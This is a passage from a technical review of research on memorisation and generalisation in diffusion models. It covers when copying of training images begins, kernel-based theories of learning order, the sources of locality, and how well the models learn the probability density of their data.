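Their largest run shows how hard it is to tell the second region from the third. The network trained on 32,768 faces for 11 million steps, and its test error stayed close to its training error. The rule predicts the first copies after 9.8 million steps, so the run ended too soon after that point to show whether the network had too few parameters to copy or would have started copying with more training.

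### Larger networks, text and an artificial grammar

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, 2025) independently reached the same conclusions with much larger networks. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, for 262,144 steps. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. The model trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, at about the time its training and test errors began to separate, and it produced no copies at that point.

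The researchers define the memorisation time by that separation, so it comes before the first copies that Bonnaire and colleagues measured. The memorisation time grew almost in proportion to n, and a rule fitted to sets of at most 2,048 images predicted it for 16,384 images to within 12%. A developer could therefore use a few small training runs to estimate when to stop a large one.

The memorisation time also grew in proportion to n when they continued training Stable Diffusion 2.1 on up to 8,192 captioned images, and when they trained a 165-million-parameter text model on Wikipedia passages. The time was almost the same for small batches as for full-batch training, as expected if the weight of each image in the average matters. But *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* reports that larger batches made copying start proportionally earlier on CIFAR-10,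 so the effect of batch size is not settled.

Favero and colleagues then repeated the experiment of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, training two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces, but compared the networks throughout training. From the same starting noise, the two networks generated nearly identical images until the memorisation time. After that, their images diverged, and each network's images came to resemble its own training set.

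Many of the faces that the networks agreed on were incoherent, and the researchers used an artificial grammar to study why. Its strings come from several levels of random rules, and a program can check whether a string obeys them all. For strings of eight symbols with three levels of rules, a network needs about 4,096 examples to learn the whole grammar. Networks trained on fewer examples produced valid strings only by copying their training data. With 16,384 examples, the network learned to generate new valid strings well before it began to copy.

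A network needs roughly 10,000 examples to learn data with five levels of rules. Given only 1,024, it learned the lower levels but never the top two. Two networks trained on separate sets of this size still learned nearly the same function until they began to copy their training examples. Stopping before copying begins therefore makes the result nearly independent of the sample, but the network can't learn the rules that require more examples.

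### The order in which a network learns

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, explain the two times by how training on one input changes the network's output on others. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect for each pair of inputs as the inner product of the output's gradients, with respect to the network's parameters, at the two inputs. In very wide networks with a suitable initialisation, the parameters barely move during training, and the kernel stays fixed. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

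The training process then has an exact solution. The Gram matrix contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. Along each of its eigenvectors, the error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue λ. Suppose one eigenvalue is 1 and another is 0.01, in units where the error is multiplied by e^(−λτ) after training time τ. At τ = 5, 0.7% of the initial error remains along the first direction and 95% along the second. So the model learns the directions with the largest eigenvalues first.

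Denoising differs from ordinary regression because training uses each example many times with fresh noise. Urfin and colleagues model this by giving each of the n examples m fixed noisy copies, so the Gram matrix has nm rows. When n is a large multiple of d, the eigenvalues that matter for the score fall into two groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Size of eigenvalues | nm/d | m |
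| Training time needed | does not depend on n | n/d |
| What the directions describe | broad patterns of variation in the data | differences between noisy copies of one example |

The table leaves out constant factors. The training time for a direction is nm/(dλ), so the gap between the two groups grows in proportion to n.

The second group disappears when m = 1, because a single noisy copy of each example does not show which part is noise. Several copies share the clean image and differ only in the noise, so the network can learn from them what to remove. A network that has learned these differences can return the clean training image from any of its noisy versions, as the exact optimum does.

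Urfin and colleagues also calculated the bias and variance of the learned score. If training stops at the best time, the squared bias falls as 1/n² and the variance as 1/n. If training runs to the end, the variance still falls as n grows, but the second group causes a bias that does not depend on n and grows as the noise level falls.

When n is much larger than d, the first group splits into several smaller ones. The network learns the simplest statistics of the data first, then more complicated ones, and still learns the directions tied to individual examples last.

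Two simpler calculations support the same scaling. Bonnaire and colleagues solved a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, and found two groups of eigenvalues there as well, with a memorisation time proportional to n when the network is wide enough. Favero and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of fixed kernels, the time needed to learn the pull toward an individual training example is at least proportional to

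n / σ^ν,

where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. It is 1 for wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime and 2 for networks with a random first layer. Halving the noise level therefore doubles or quadruples the time needed. In their experiments with small networks, the same scaling held when the network's internal features changed during training.

### Removing the slow directions

If the second group of eigenvalues causes copying, removing it should prevent copying. Urfin and colleagues tested this on greyscale CelebA faces with the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They used between 256 and 3,072 faces, with eight noisy copies of each, and generated images using only the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Keeping more directions has roughly the same effect as training for longer.

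As r grew, the images improved at about the same value of r for every n, while copying began at a value proportional to n. For the smallest sets, copying therefore began before the images became good. For large enough sets, the test error was lowest at r ≈ n. With 3,072 faces, the researchers started the sampler from noise that they had paired with particular training images. The results were blurred at small r. At intermediate values they were new faces that differed from the paired images in gender, hairstyle and accessories. With all directions included, every result was the paired training image.

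The theory only partly matched the face photographs, since it predicts d large eigenvalues and the photographs had about n. Urfin and colleagues suspect this is because photographs vary unevenly, with most of the variance in a few directions.

Their second test trained an ordinary U-Net, whose kernel changed during training, on 256 faces. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix still fell into two groups, separated at about the 256th, and stayed separated as the share of copies rose from zero to 86%. The researchers then added a penalty on the size of the parameters. In the lazy regime, a penalty of strength γ multiplies the contribution of a direction with eigenvalue λ by about λ/(λ + γ). Directions with λ = 100γ therefore keep 99% of their contribution, and those with λ = γ/100 keep 1%.

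They set γ to the nth largest eigenvalue and updated it during training. Over 10,000 training steps, none of the network's samples were copies, compared with about half without the penalty, and the test error was no worse. This is the best evidence that the slow directions cause copying, because the researchers changed those directions and the copying stopped. However, they used a single training set of 256 faces, which is too small to show whether the penalty also preserves image quality in a large model.

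### Overfitting well before copying

Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyse the same lazy regime but average over all possible noise instead of a few fixed copies. When each noise level has its own model and the number of examples is proportional to d, training passes through three phases.

In the first phase, which lasts for a time proportional to d, the denoiser learns the covariance of the data, starting with the directions of largest variance. The learned denoiser resembles the Gaussian denoiser, and the test error reaches its minimum.

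In the second phase, whose length grows as a higher power of d, the training error falls to nearly zero as the network forms narrow bumps in its output around the training examples. Everywhere else, the network gradually loses the covariance it had learned, until it returns the mean of the data. The test error then equals the full variance of the data.

The third phase takes longer than any power of d. The network approaches the exact training optimum only in this phase. That optimum maps a noisy test image to some training image, so the sampler copies. The test error doubles because the squared distance between two independent images is, on average, twice the variance.

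During the second phase, the network is severely overfitted but doesn't copy training examples. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that in the first phase and the early part of the second, sampling paths stay far from every training example, so they never reach the bumps. The samples come from a Gaussian distribution.

In both analyses, networks learn shared structure first. But in Urfin and colleagues' theory, the time n/d marks the start of overfitting, and copying may come much later. They acknowledge that the lazy networks they study can fully reproduce training examples only if n grows faster than any power of d. Bonnaire and colleagues also saw overfitting before copying in their U-Nets, with a delay proportional to n.

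Within the training times that the proof covers, a lazy network with n proportional to d generates at most a Gaussian approximation of its data. Real diffusion models generate recognisable faces, which a Gaussian can't describe. The theory therefore explains why networks learn example-specific detail last, but not how real networks learn the shapes in photographs before then. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues suggest that the explanation could be features that change during training, architectures such as convolutions, or data of genuinely low dimension.

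### Large learning rates

Another explanation is that training can't settle at the exact optimum, however long it runs. Suppose gradient descent with learning rate η is near a minimum where the loss has curvature h. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance shrinks only if ηh is below 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent therefore cannot settle in a minimum with curvature above 20, and larger rates require flatter minima.

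Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, apply this to one-dimensional data and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For these networks, a flat minimum with low training error corresponds to a function with a small total change in slope, the quantity Chen used to explain smoothing. The exact optimum's total change in slope grows at least as fast as 1/σ⁴ as the noise level σ falls. They prove that, at sufficiently low noise, stochastic gradient descent cannot settle arbitrarily close to the exact optimum if the learning rate exceeds a threshold proportional to σ².

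The theorem guarantees a gap between the network's training error and the exact optimum, but the guaranteed gap is very small. Its size depends on a cap that the researchers place on the network's output weights. With the cap they suggest, which grows as 1/σ⁶, the gap shrinks as σ²⁰. A network could satisfy the theorem and still be close enough to the optimum to copy its training data.

The experiments show a larger effect than the theorem guarantees. Wu and colleagues trained networks on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and scaled the length of training to compensate for the learning rate. With a rate of 0.05, the samples clustered near the training points. With a rate of 2, they were spread much like the true distribution. The choice of a Gaussian favours large rates, because they push the network toward a linear function, which generates a Gaussian. Wu and colleagues caution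 that a larger rate does not necessarily improve sample quality.

Learning rates alone cannot explain the results on faces. Bonnaire and colleagues used the same learning rate for all their U-Nets, and almost half of the samples from the network trained on 1,024 faces were still copies after 1.62 million steps. A higher rate might have prevented this, but at the rate they used, larger training sets only delayed the start of copying.

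### Networks too small to copy

The simplest reason a diffusion model may not copy its training data is that it has too few parameters. George, Veiga and Macris studied this in the network with a random first layer that Bonnaire and colleagues later used. Bonnaire and colleagues report that such a network can no longer memorise its training data once there are more examples than hidden units. Each hidden unit has d trained output weights and each example contains d numbers, so at this threshold the network has one trained weight for every number in the training set. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* cites work by Buchanan and colleagues (2025) on how large a network must be to memorise data from a mixture of Gaussians.

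Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on 100,000 faces each and found that they generated nearly the same images. One objection is that the networks may have agreed only because they were too small to store their training sets. Each network had 7.6 million parameters, while its training set contained 640 million pixel values, or about 84 per parameter.

The objection is probably right that these networks could not have copied their training sets. If the threshold of one weight per number applied to them, they could store about 1,200 faces. This estimate is rough because a U-Net reuses each weight at many positions and photographs can be compressed. But it fits the results of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, whose networks produced distorted training faces when trained on 1,000 images and new faces when trained on 100,000.

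However, networks can agree without a shortage of parameters. In the experiment by Favero and colleagues, the two networks agreed at first and then drifted toward their own training sets, so they had enough parameters to store much of that data. They agreed at first because they had not yet learned what distinguished one set from the other. But the faces they agreed on were often incoherent, so the earlier experiment remains the stronger evidence that separate samples can lead to the same good denoiser.

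A lack of parameters also doesn't explain why many larger networks don't copy. By the same rough count, the 56-million-parameter model that Gu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 could store about 18,000 images, yet it seldom copied when trained on 10,000. With that many images, limited training time is a likelier explanation than network size.

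## Whether the network, the data or the training does the work

Whether a model copies its training images depends on how many there are, the network's size and structure, and the length of training. Many experiments change more than one of these at once. A wider network, for example, can store more and also learns faster. To measure what each factor contributes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. Such experiments can address a dispute about the source of locality, which Kamb and Ganguli attribute to the network's convolutions.

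### Locality from the statistics of the images

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that networks rely on nearby pixels because nearby pixels are correlated in photographs. They start from the Gaussian denoiser, also called the Wiener filter. For data with mean zero, its output is Wy, with

W = Σ_k [λ_k / (λ_k + σ²)] u_k u_kᵀ.

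Row q of the matrix W gives the response of output pixel q to every input pixel. The formula for W contains only the noise level and the covariance of the images, so any locality in W comes from the data.

Suppose the statistics of the images are the same at every position. The principal directions are then sine waves, and in photographs the variance of a wave falls with its frequency k roughly as A/k², where A is a constant. The shrinkage factor becomes 1/(1 + σ²k²/A), which keeps low frequencies and removes high ones. For a one-dimensional signal, the response to a pixel at distance r is proportional to e^(−r√A/σ), so the best linear denoiser is local, and halving the noise halves the width of the neighbourhood it uses. At very low noise, each output pixel depends only on the same input pixel. The patches that trained networks use also shrink as the noise falls.

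Lukoianov and colleagues compared a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how strongly the central output pixel responds to each input pixel, averaged over 32 samples, at several stages of denoising. The two networks had similar response patterns, and both resembled the Gaussian denoiser's. The transformer's attention layers can reach every position in the image, so its locality cannot come from convolutions.

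The portraits in CelebA-HQ are centred and share one scale, so their statistics depend on position. Square patches cannot describe a U-Net's response pattern on these images, because the pattern changed from pixel to pixel and linked distant regions such as the two eyes.

The researchers then changed the data and kept the architecture. They added a faint letter W in a random colour at the same place in every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net on the modified images. At low noise, the network's response pattern took the shape of the letter.

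At the weaker of the two strengths tested, the random colour changes each value by at most 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Noise of σ = 0.2 hides this change in any one pixel. But if the letter covers 100 pixels, averaging them reduces the noise to roughly 0.02, which makes the colour easy to estimate. A good denoiser therefore has to use the whole letter, even when the colour change is this faint.

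The experiment shows that convolutions do not force a U-Net to be local. It is weaker evidence that the U-Net has no preference for local patterns, because any good denoiser would have had to learn the letter. The faces with rearranged pixels are a better test of that preference. Rearranging the pixels does not change the Gaussian denoiser's error, but the convolutional network of Kadkhodaie and colleagues did far worse on the rearranged faces. Convolutions therefore make local patterns easier to learn, though the network can also learn others.

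### How well the covariance predicts individual images

To generate images, Lukoianov and colleagues kept the weighted average over training images that Kamb and Ganguli had derived, but replaced the square patches with masks. To compute output pixel q, they compared images only at the input pixels whose entry in row q of W exceeds 2% of that row's largest entry. The masks differ between pixels and noise levels and can be computed without a trained network. The researchers also tried comparing patches across positions, as translation equivariance would suggest, but this slowed the sampler without improving the match.

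In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) later rebuilt this model and competing models in a common framework. The table gives the average r² between each method's CIFAR-10 images and the images a trained network generated from the same noise.

| Method | Lukoianov and colleagues | Niedoba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training optimum | −0.55 | −0.14 |
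| Gaussian denoiser | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Square patches from any position | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Patches shaped by a trained network's responses | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Masks from the covariance | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The columns differ partly because the target networks differ. Lukoianov and colleagues used a U-Net without attention and 128 starting noises, while Niedoba and colleagues used a published U-Net and 1,000. In both tests, the masks did better than the other patches on CIFAR-10, although they needed no information from a network. In the second test, the Gaussian denoiser had a higher r² than the masks but also a higher squared error (0.055 against 0.043).

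The two teams got different results on portraits. Lukoianov and colleagues measured an r² of 0.90 for the masks on CelebA-HQ, against 0.82 for the Gaussian denoiser and 0.80 for square patches. Niedoba and colleagues used a different set of portraits and measured 0.69 for the masks and 0.73 for the Gaussian denoiser. On animal faces, the masks scored only 0.38, against 0.68 for the Gaussian denoiser. The covariance predicts the broad result, but the masks don't reliably improve on the Gaussian denoiser.

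The score of 0.30 for square patches is also far below the 0.90 that Kamb and Ganguli reported for a small U-Net on the same dataset. Differences in implementation may explain part of the gap, but if larger networks follow the patch formula less closely on the same images, the data alone cannot determine what a network learns.

Niedoba and colleagues also tested whether each pixel in a patch should count equally. Lukoianov and colleagues had proved that counting pixels equally gives the lowest training error for a denoiser that sees only certain pixels. Such a denoiser can undo the multiplication of each pixel by a known nonzero weight, so only the choice of visible pixels matters. But when Niedoba and colleagues fitted graded weights to a trained network, all three patch models they tried matched the network better. Trained networks therefore differ from ideal denoisers with a sharply limited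 view, and seem to rely gradually less on pixels that are farther away.

With patches shaped by a network's responses, fitting the weights raised r² on CIFAR-10 from 0.67 to 0.73. Adding 50,000 images generated by a diffusion model to the average raised r² to 0.76. Mirrored training images also helped at every noise level tested. Shifted or rotated copies helped at low noise, but some of them made the match worse at higher noise, which is further evidence against strict translation equivariance. Even the best version had about two and a half times the squared error of a second trained network, and its images had artefacts and lacked overall coherence.

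Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the main role of the architecture is to capture the locality already present in the data, although it also influences image quality. They acknowledge that their analysis makes a strong assumption, that the response pattern is the same for every input image. The harmonic patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found follow the contours of each image, which an average over the whole dataset cannot describe. This image-dependent part could explain much of the remaining gap. It could come from the architecture or from properties of photographs that the covariance does not capture, and agreement between two U-Nets trained on the same images is not enough to distinguish these two sources.

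### What transformers learn and what helps them

A transformer has less built-in preference for nearby pixels than a convolutional network, so it is useful for testing how locality arises. An and colleagues examined the attention maps of transformers trained directly on pixels. An attention map contains the weight each output position gives to each input position. After training on ten images, the weights were much the same for every output position. As the training set grew to 100,000 images, each position began to attend mainly to its neighbours. The maps hardly changed from one input image to another.

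One would expect this if locality came from the data. Ten images vary along at most nine directions, and each direction usually involves pixels across the whole image, so even the best linear denoiser for those images is not local. Only a larger sample shows that nearby pixels vary together throughout the image.

An and colleagues then built locality into the network by restricting some of the 12 attention layers in each transformer to small windows around each position. They trained each model for 400,000 steps. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of their smaller transformer.

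| Layers restricted to windows | CelebA, 10,000 images | CelebA, 100,000 | ImageNet, 10,000 | ImageNet, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
| First six, 3 to 13 pixels wide | 8.5 | 2.5 | 43.9 | 18.1 |
| First nine, 3 to 7 pixels wide | 7.2 | 3.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| Last six, 3 to 13 pixels wide | 18.1 | 2.4 | 59.9 | 17.6 |

Tight windows in the early layers improved the results substantially with 10,000 images but made them worse with 100,000. Built-in locality thus substitutes for data, but it hurts results once the network has enough images to learn the right pattern itself. The effect also depends on which layers have the windows. In the last layers, they made the results worse with 10,000 images and did little or no harm with 100,000.

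A model can improve its inception distance by copying training images, but copying is unlikely to explain these gains. Six early windows also narrowed the gap between training and test denoising error on all six datasets and in both model sizes tested. Reducing the number of parameters by sharing them between attention blocks helped less, so the benefit seems to come more from locality than from a smaller capacity to store images.

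### Sweeps over data, size and optimiser settings

An and colleagues changed the structure of the network. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) instead kept to one U-Net design and changed almost everything else. They trained class-conditional flow-matching models on CIFAR-10 and varied four settings:

- the number of training images, from 2,048 to 16,384;
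- the number of parameters, from 3 million to 201 million;
- the batch size, from 16 to 128;
- the learning rate, from 0.00001 to 0.0004, close to the point where training diverges.

Like Favero and colleagues, they took memorisation to start at the step where the test loss begins to separate from the training loss. They counted a generated image as a copy if its SSCD similarity to a training image exceeded 0.6. They measured quality with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two sets of image features onto many directions, one at a time, and averages the distances between the projections. The best quality was the smallest distance reached before memorisation started.

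| Change | Start of memorisation | Best quality before it |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | later, in proportion to their number | better |
| More parameters | sooner | better |
| Larger batches | sooner, in inverse proportion to batch size | worse |
| Higher learning rate | later, if time is steps multiplied by learning rate | better |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile with the idea that the ratio of capacity to data decides everything. A network with 26 million parameters and 2,048 images has about 12,000 parameters per image, and so does one with 201 million parameters and 16,384 images. The second should still produce better images, because more data and more parameters each improve the best quality. Shrinking a network would lower the ratio and delay copying, but it would also make the images worse. The ratio may still describe when copying starts, but the quality reached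 by then needs another explanation.

The optimiser settings also changed the quality the model reached before it began copying its training data. Theories of large learning rates, including the one by Wu, Marion and colleagues, describe the solutions where training can settle, but here the benefit appeared long before the network settled. Marion and Wu therefore call for a theory of the path that training takes.

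The distance between generated and real images unexpectedly fell, rose and then fell again during training. In the middle phase, the model had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the real one. One possible explanation was that the network learned different noise levels at different speeds, but the losses at separate noise levels showed no meaningful pattern. The cause remains unknown, and the same rise did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

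Throughout training, the generated images were almost as far from the training images as from the test images, even as the model went from producing new images to producing copies. By the triangle inequality, these two distances can differ by at most the distance between the training and test sets, which is small because both are samples from one distribution. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a good new sample from a copy, and the comparisons of best quality depend on correctly identifying when memorisation began. The sweeps also used a single small dataset, and Marion and Wu caution that the findings may not all carry over to larger models.

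### Is early stopping a sufficient explanation?

Marion and Wu argue that researchers have largely explained why diffusion models do not copy their training images in practice. The training time before copying starts grows in proportion to the number of images, and training stops first. By this rule, copying would start 625 times later on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet than on 2,048 images, if nothing else changed. They argue that research should turn to what a model learns before copying starts.

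They also argue that proofs of fast convergence cannot explain the success of diffusion models, because the networks normally used are large enough to store their training sets.

If copying starts after a number of training steps proportional to the number of images divided by the batch size, it starts after a fixed number of passes through the training set. This conflicts with the full-batch experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, where larger sets needed more passes before copying began. Predicting when a large model will start copying therefore requires knowing which rule applies at its batch size and accounting for the model's size, since larger networks copy sooner.

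Early stopping also does not determine which function the network has learned when training stops. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli found that networks early in training closely match the patch denoiser, a formula that involves no training. On this view, the limited information in small patches explains both why the network does not copy training images and what its new images contain, and early stopping only keeps the network close to the patch denoiser. However, the theory assumes this limit on information and does not explain why training first brings networks close to the patch denoiser.

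Early stopping is also unnecessary in some cases. The small ResNet that Kamb and Ganguli studied has a window at most 17 pixels wide, so it cannot compare whole 32-by-32-pixel images however long it trains. Marion and Wu's experiments don't cover such cases because they used only U-Nets. Marion and Wu do list architecture and the geometry of the data among the factors that shape what a model learns before it starts copying, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the absence of copying still needs explaining.

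### Where the explanations fit together and how to separate them

The theory of Urfin and colleagues shows how the network, the data and the training could all matter at once. In a very wide network, the architecture determines the neural tangent kernel, the kernel's values on the training images determine the order of learning, and the stopping time determines how far learning gets. The theory is compatible with local patterns coming from the data, convolutions making those patterns faster to learn, and copying starting late in training.

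The explanations still predict different results when a network's structure does not suit its data. They all predict good images when the two are well matched, so ordinary photographs are a poor test. A better test would be to train a U-Net and a transformer with equal numbers of parameters on ordinary faces and on faces with rearranged pixels. The transformer would treat each pixel as a separate tile and learn its own code for each position, so it would start with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Rearranging the pixels should therefore not affect it, so it would serve as a control. Researchers would repeat this with several training set sizes and record each network's lowest test error and when it starts to memorise.

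| Main cause of good results before copying | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Statistics of the data | Both networks reach similar errors, and rearranging the pixels makes little difference to either |
| Structure of the network | The U-Net does much better than the transformer on ordinary faces and loses this advantage on rearranged ones, at every set size |
| Length of training | The U-Net learns rearranged faces more slowly, but catches up when a larger set delays copying and training continues for longer |

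The existing result on rearranged faces is evidence against the first row, at least for convolutional networks trained on 100,000 images. It is consistent with both of the other rows, because a high error after one training run could mean either that the network cannot learn the rearranged faces well or that it needs more images and more training steps. Training the same network on larger sets and for longer would distinguish these two explanations.

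## Whether the filled gaps follow the true distribution

A model that doesn't copy its training images could still generate new images from the wrong distribution. Some researchers argue that trained models come close to the true distribution p. Others argue that the models learn which images are possible, but only roughly how probable each one is.

### Comparing probabilities instead of pictures

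Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared the faces that two separately trained networks generated from the same noise. A more direct test compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same image. An ordinary diffusion model does not output these probabilities because it learns only the score, which is the gradient of the log-density. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to output the log-density itself.

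When the data form separate groups, the score, which is the slope of the log density, is a poor guide to the density itself. Suppose 70% of the data lie in a tight cluster around −1 and 30% around +1. At low noise, the score near each cluster is the same whatever the proportions. The proportions affect the score only at noise levels high enough for the clusters to overlap.

Dual score matching therefore trains a network U(y, σ) to estimate −log p_σ(y) by fitting two of its derivatives. The derivative with respect to y is the negative score, which the network learns by denoising. The other is the derivative with respect to the noise variance t = σ², which equals

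∂U/∂t = E[ d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) | y ].

Training can fit this the same way it fits the denoiser, because x and y are both known for every noisy training example. The second objective links the heights at different noise levels. At the highest noise level the distribution is practically a Gaussian, whose height is known, and this determines the remaining constant.

Guth and colleagues first tested the method on a known distribution, using 100,000 samples from two overlaid Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Denoising alone gave accurate slopes where the data lay but the wrong relative height for the two Gaussians, and the second objective corrected the height. The test was easy because the network only had to learn the coefficients of a formula that already had the right form.

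In one experiment, two networks each trained on N ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, drawn from separate halves of the training set. Both networks then computed log-probabilities for all 2N images. At N = 10 they gave very different values for the same image. The values converged as N grew, and at N = 100,000 they were nearly equal for every image. The networks needed more data to agree on the most probable images than on the others.

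Like the agreement between generated faces, this measures variance, not bias, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence that the bias is small is the average probability the model assigns to unseen images, which they express as a code length of 3.36 bits per dimension. Seven other models range from 2.99 to 3.81 (lower is better). However, differences in how researchers shrink the images, handle rounded pixel values and estimate the probabilities can each shift these figures by about as much as the gaps between models.

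Later work has not settled whether energy models are biased. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports a model that achieves a better likelihood than dual score matching and assigns higher probability to sharp images than to blurry ones. When Guth and colleagues altered images step by step to raise their probability, the images mostly became smoother. The two tests may not be comparable, but if the models rank blurry images differently, at least one of them is biased despite its good average likelihood. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends dual score matching to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, and finds that the additional objective also improves denoising.

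### How precise the probabilities would have to be

Guth and colleagues measure log-probability in decibels per dimension, where an increase of 10 decibels multiplies the density by ten for each of the d dimensions. For greyscale test images, with d = 4,096, the values span 34.4 decibels per dimension, so the most probable image has about 10^14,000 times the density of the least probable. The most probable images show small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable are densely textured. Textured images still appear in the dataset because there are so many more of them, which almost exactly offsets their low density.

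The two networks agreed to within about 0.1 decibels per dimension. That difference is tiny compared with the range, but over 4,096 dimensions it can add up to a factor of about 10^41 in the density of a single image.

This error is far too large to infer how often each kind of image occurs. Suppose the data consist of two classes, each spread evenly over its own region. The density in a region is the frequency of its class divided by the region's volume, which grows as the dth power of the region's width. If one region is 1% wider than the other in every dimension, its volume is about 5 × 10^17 times larger, but changing the split between the classes from 50:50 to 90:10 changes the ratio of their densities only ninefold. Guth and colleagues estimate that recovering frequencies to within 10% would require a precision of about 0.0002 decibels per dimension, 500 times finer than they achieved.

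The agreement is therefore good evidence that 100,000 images are enough for two networks to learn nearly the same volumes, which are the hard part of estimating a high-dimensional distribution. We can infer almost nothing from it about whether the model generates each kind of image as often as it should. Those frequencies are much easier to check, by generating many images and counting how many there are of each kind.

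### Local dimension varies between images

The same network gives an estimate of how many dimensions the data have near a particular image x:

d_eff(x, σ) = E[‖x − D*(y)‖² | x] / σ².

The effective dimension d_eff is the sum of the eigenvalues of the best denoiser's Jacobian, averaged over images. If the data filled a flat subspace of d* dimensions, the best denoiser would remove all the noise except the part within the subspace, so d_eff would equal d*. Guth and colleagues use their network in place of the best denoiser, which tends to make their estimate of d_eff too high.

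They found that photographs do not all have the same local dimension. At noise levels from about σ = 0.00003 to σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the dimension around an image took almost every value from near 0 to near 4,096, depending on the image. The surroundings of probable images were low-dimensional even at small scales, while those of densely textured images were nearly full-dimensional even at fairly large scales. The estimates below σ ≈ 0.003 are less reliable because the images' pixel values are rounded.

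Explanations that rely on one low-dimensional surface give convergence rates that are useless when the surface has thousands of dimensions. Guth and colleagues conclude that the dimensions they measured are too high to explain how diffusion models avoid the curse of dimensionality, and that photographs must have some further regularity that nobody has described.

### The surface is easier to learn than the density on it

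The weaker claim is that diffusion models learn where the data lie much better than how probability is spread there. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, derive this from the form of the log-density at low noise. If the data lie on a smooth surface, then for y near the surface

log p_σ(y) ≈ −dist(y)²/(2σ²) + log p(y*) + curvature term + constant,

where dist(y) is the distance from y to the surface and y* is the nearest point on it. The first part grows without limit as σ falls, while the part that contains the density p stays the same size. The denoiser's output is y plus σ² times the score, so

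D(y, σ) ≈ y* + σ² × (slope of log p along the surface + curvature term).

At low noise, denoising therefore consists almost entirely of moving y to the nearest point on the surface. The density shifts the output by only σ² times the density's slope. The table compares this shift, for a slope of 1, with the displacement that noise causes in each direction.

| Noise level σ | Displacement by noise | Shift due to the density |
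|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

A denoiser that is off by 0.001 at σ = 0.01 still removes most of the noise and returns points very near the surface. But its error is ten times larger than the shift that carries the information about density.

Li and colleagues prove that the samples concentrate on the surface if the error in the score of the generated distribution is small compared with 1/σ² as σ falls. They also prove that the error has to shrink to zero for the samples to follow p. If the error merely stays bounded, the samples can follow any smooth density on the surface, because the scores of two densities on the same surface differ by the slope of the logarithm of their ratio, which does not grow as the noise falls.

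In one experiment, a network was trained on points distributed unevenly around an ellipse. At noise level σ = 0.01, a sampler followed the learned score and added fresh noise at each step until its distribution stopped changing. The resulting distribution differed substantially from the true one. Multiplying the learned score by a power of σ makes the density term negligible but keeps a strong pull toward the ellipse. With this change, the samples spread evenly around the ellipse, as the theory predicts. The network had thus learned the ellipse well but not the density of points along it.

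The experiment exaggerates the problem for ordinary diffusion models because its sampler uses a single low noise level. An ordinary diffusion sampler sets the rough share of samples in each region at high noise, when samples can still move easily between regions, and its last steps move each sample only a short way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not track errors through sampling. They also measure difficulty by how accurate the score must be, and do not determine how many training examples each level of accuracy requires.

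### Counting the examples

Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) give such a count in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*. Their two-stage sampler first uses a score close to the exact training optimum, down to a fixed noise level. This introduces little error with enough data, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy true distribution and the noisy training set at a fixed noise level shrinks roughly as 1/n. Below that level, the sampler only moves each sample onto the learned surface. The output distribution approaches p blurred with a fixed amount of noise and projected back onto the surface.

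If the surface has smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has, the largest distance between the learned and the true surface shrinks as n^(−β/d*), up to logarithmic factors. If the density on the surface has no smoothness, the error in estimating the whole distribution shrinks only as n^(−1/d*).

Shen and colleagues also study how finely the model's samples cover the surface. The model covers the surface at scale δ if it gives every patch of radius δ at least a fixed fraction of the patch's true probability. They prove that the model achieves this at scale n^(−β/(4d*)). The training examples alone cover the surface only at scale n^(−1/d*), because smaller patches may contain no example. The table gives values for d* = 20, n = 100,000 and a surface about one unit across, ignoring constants and logarithms.

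| Smoothness β | Error in the surface | Scale of coverage by the model | Scale of coverage by the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
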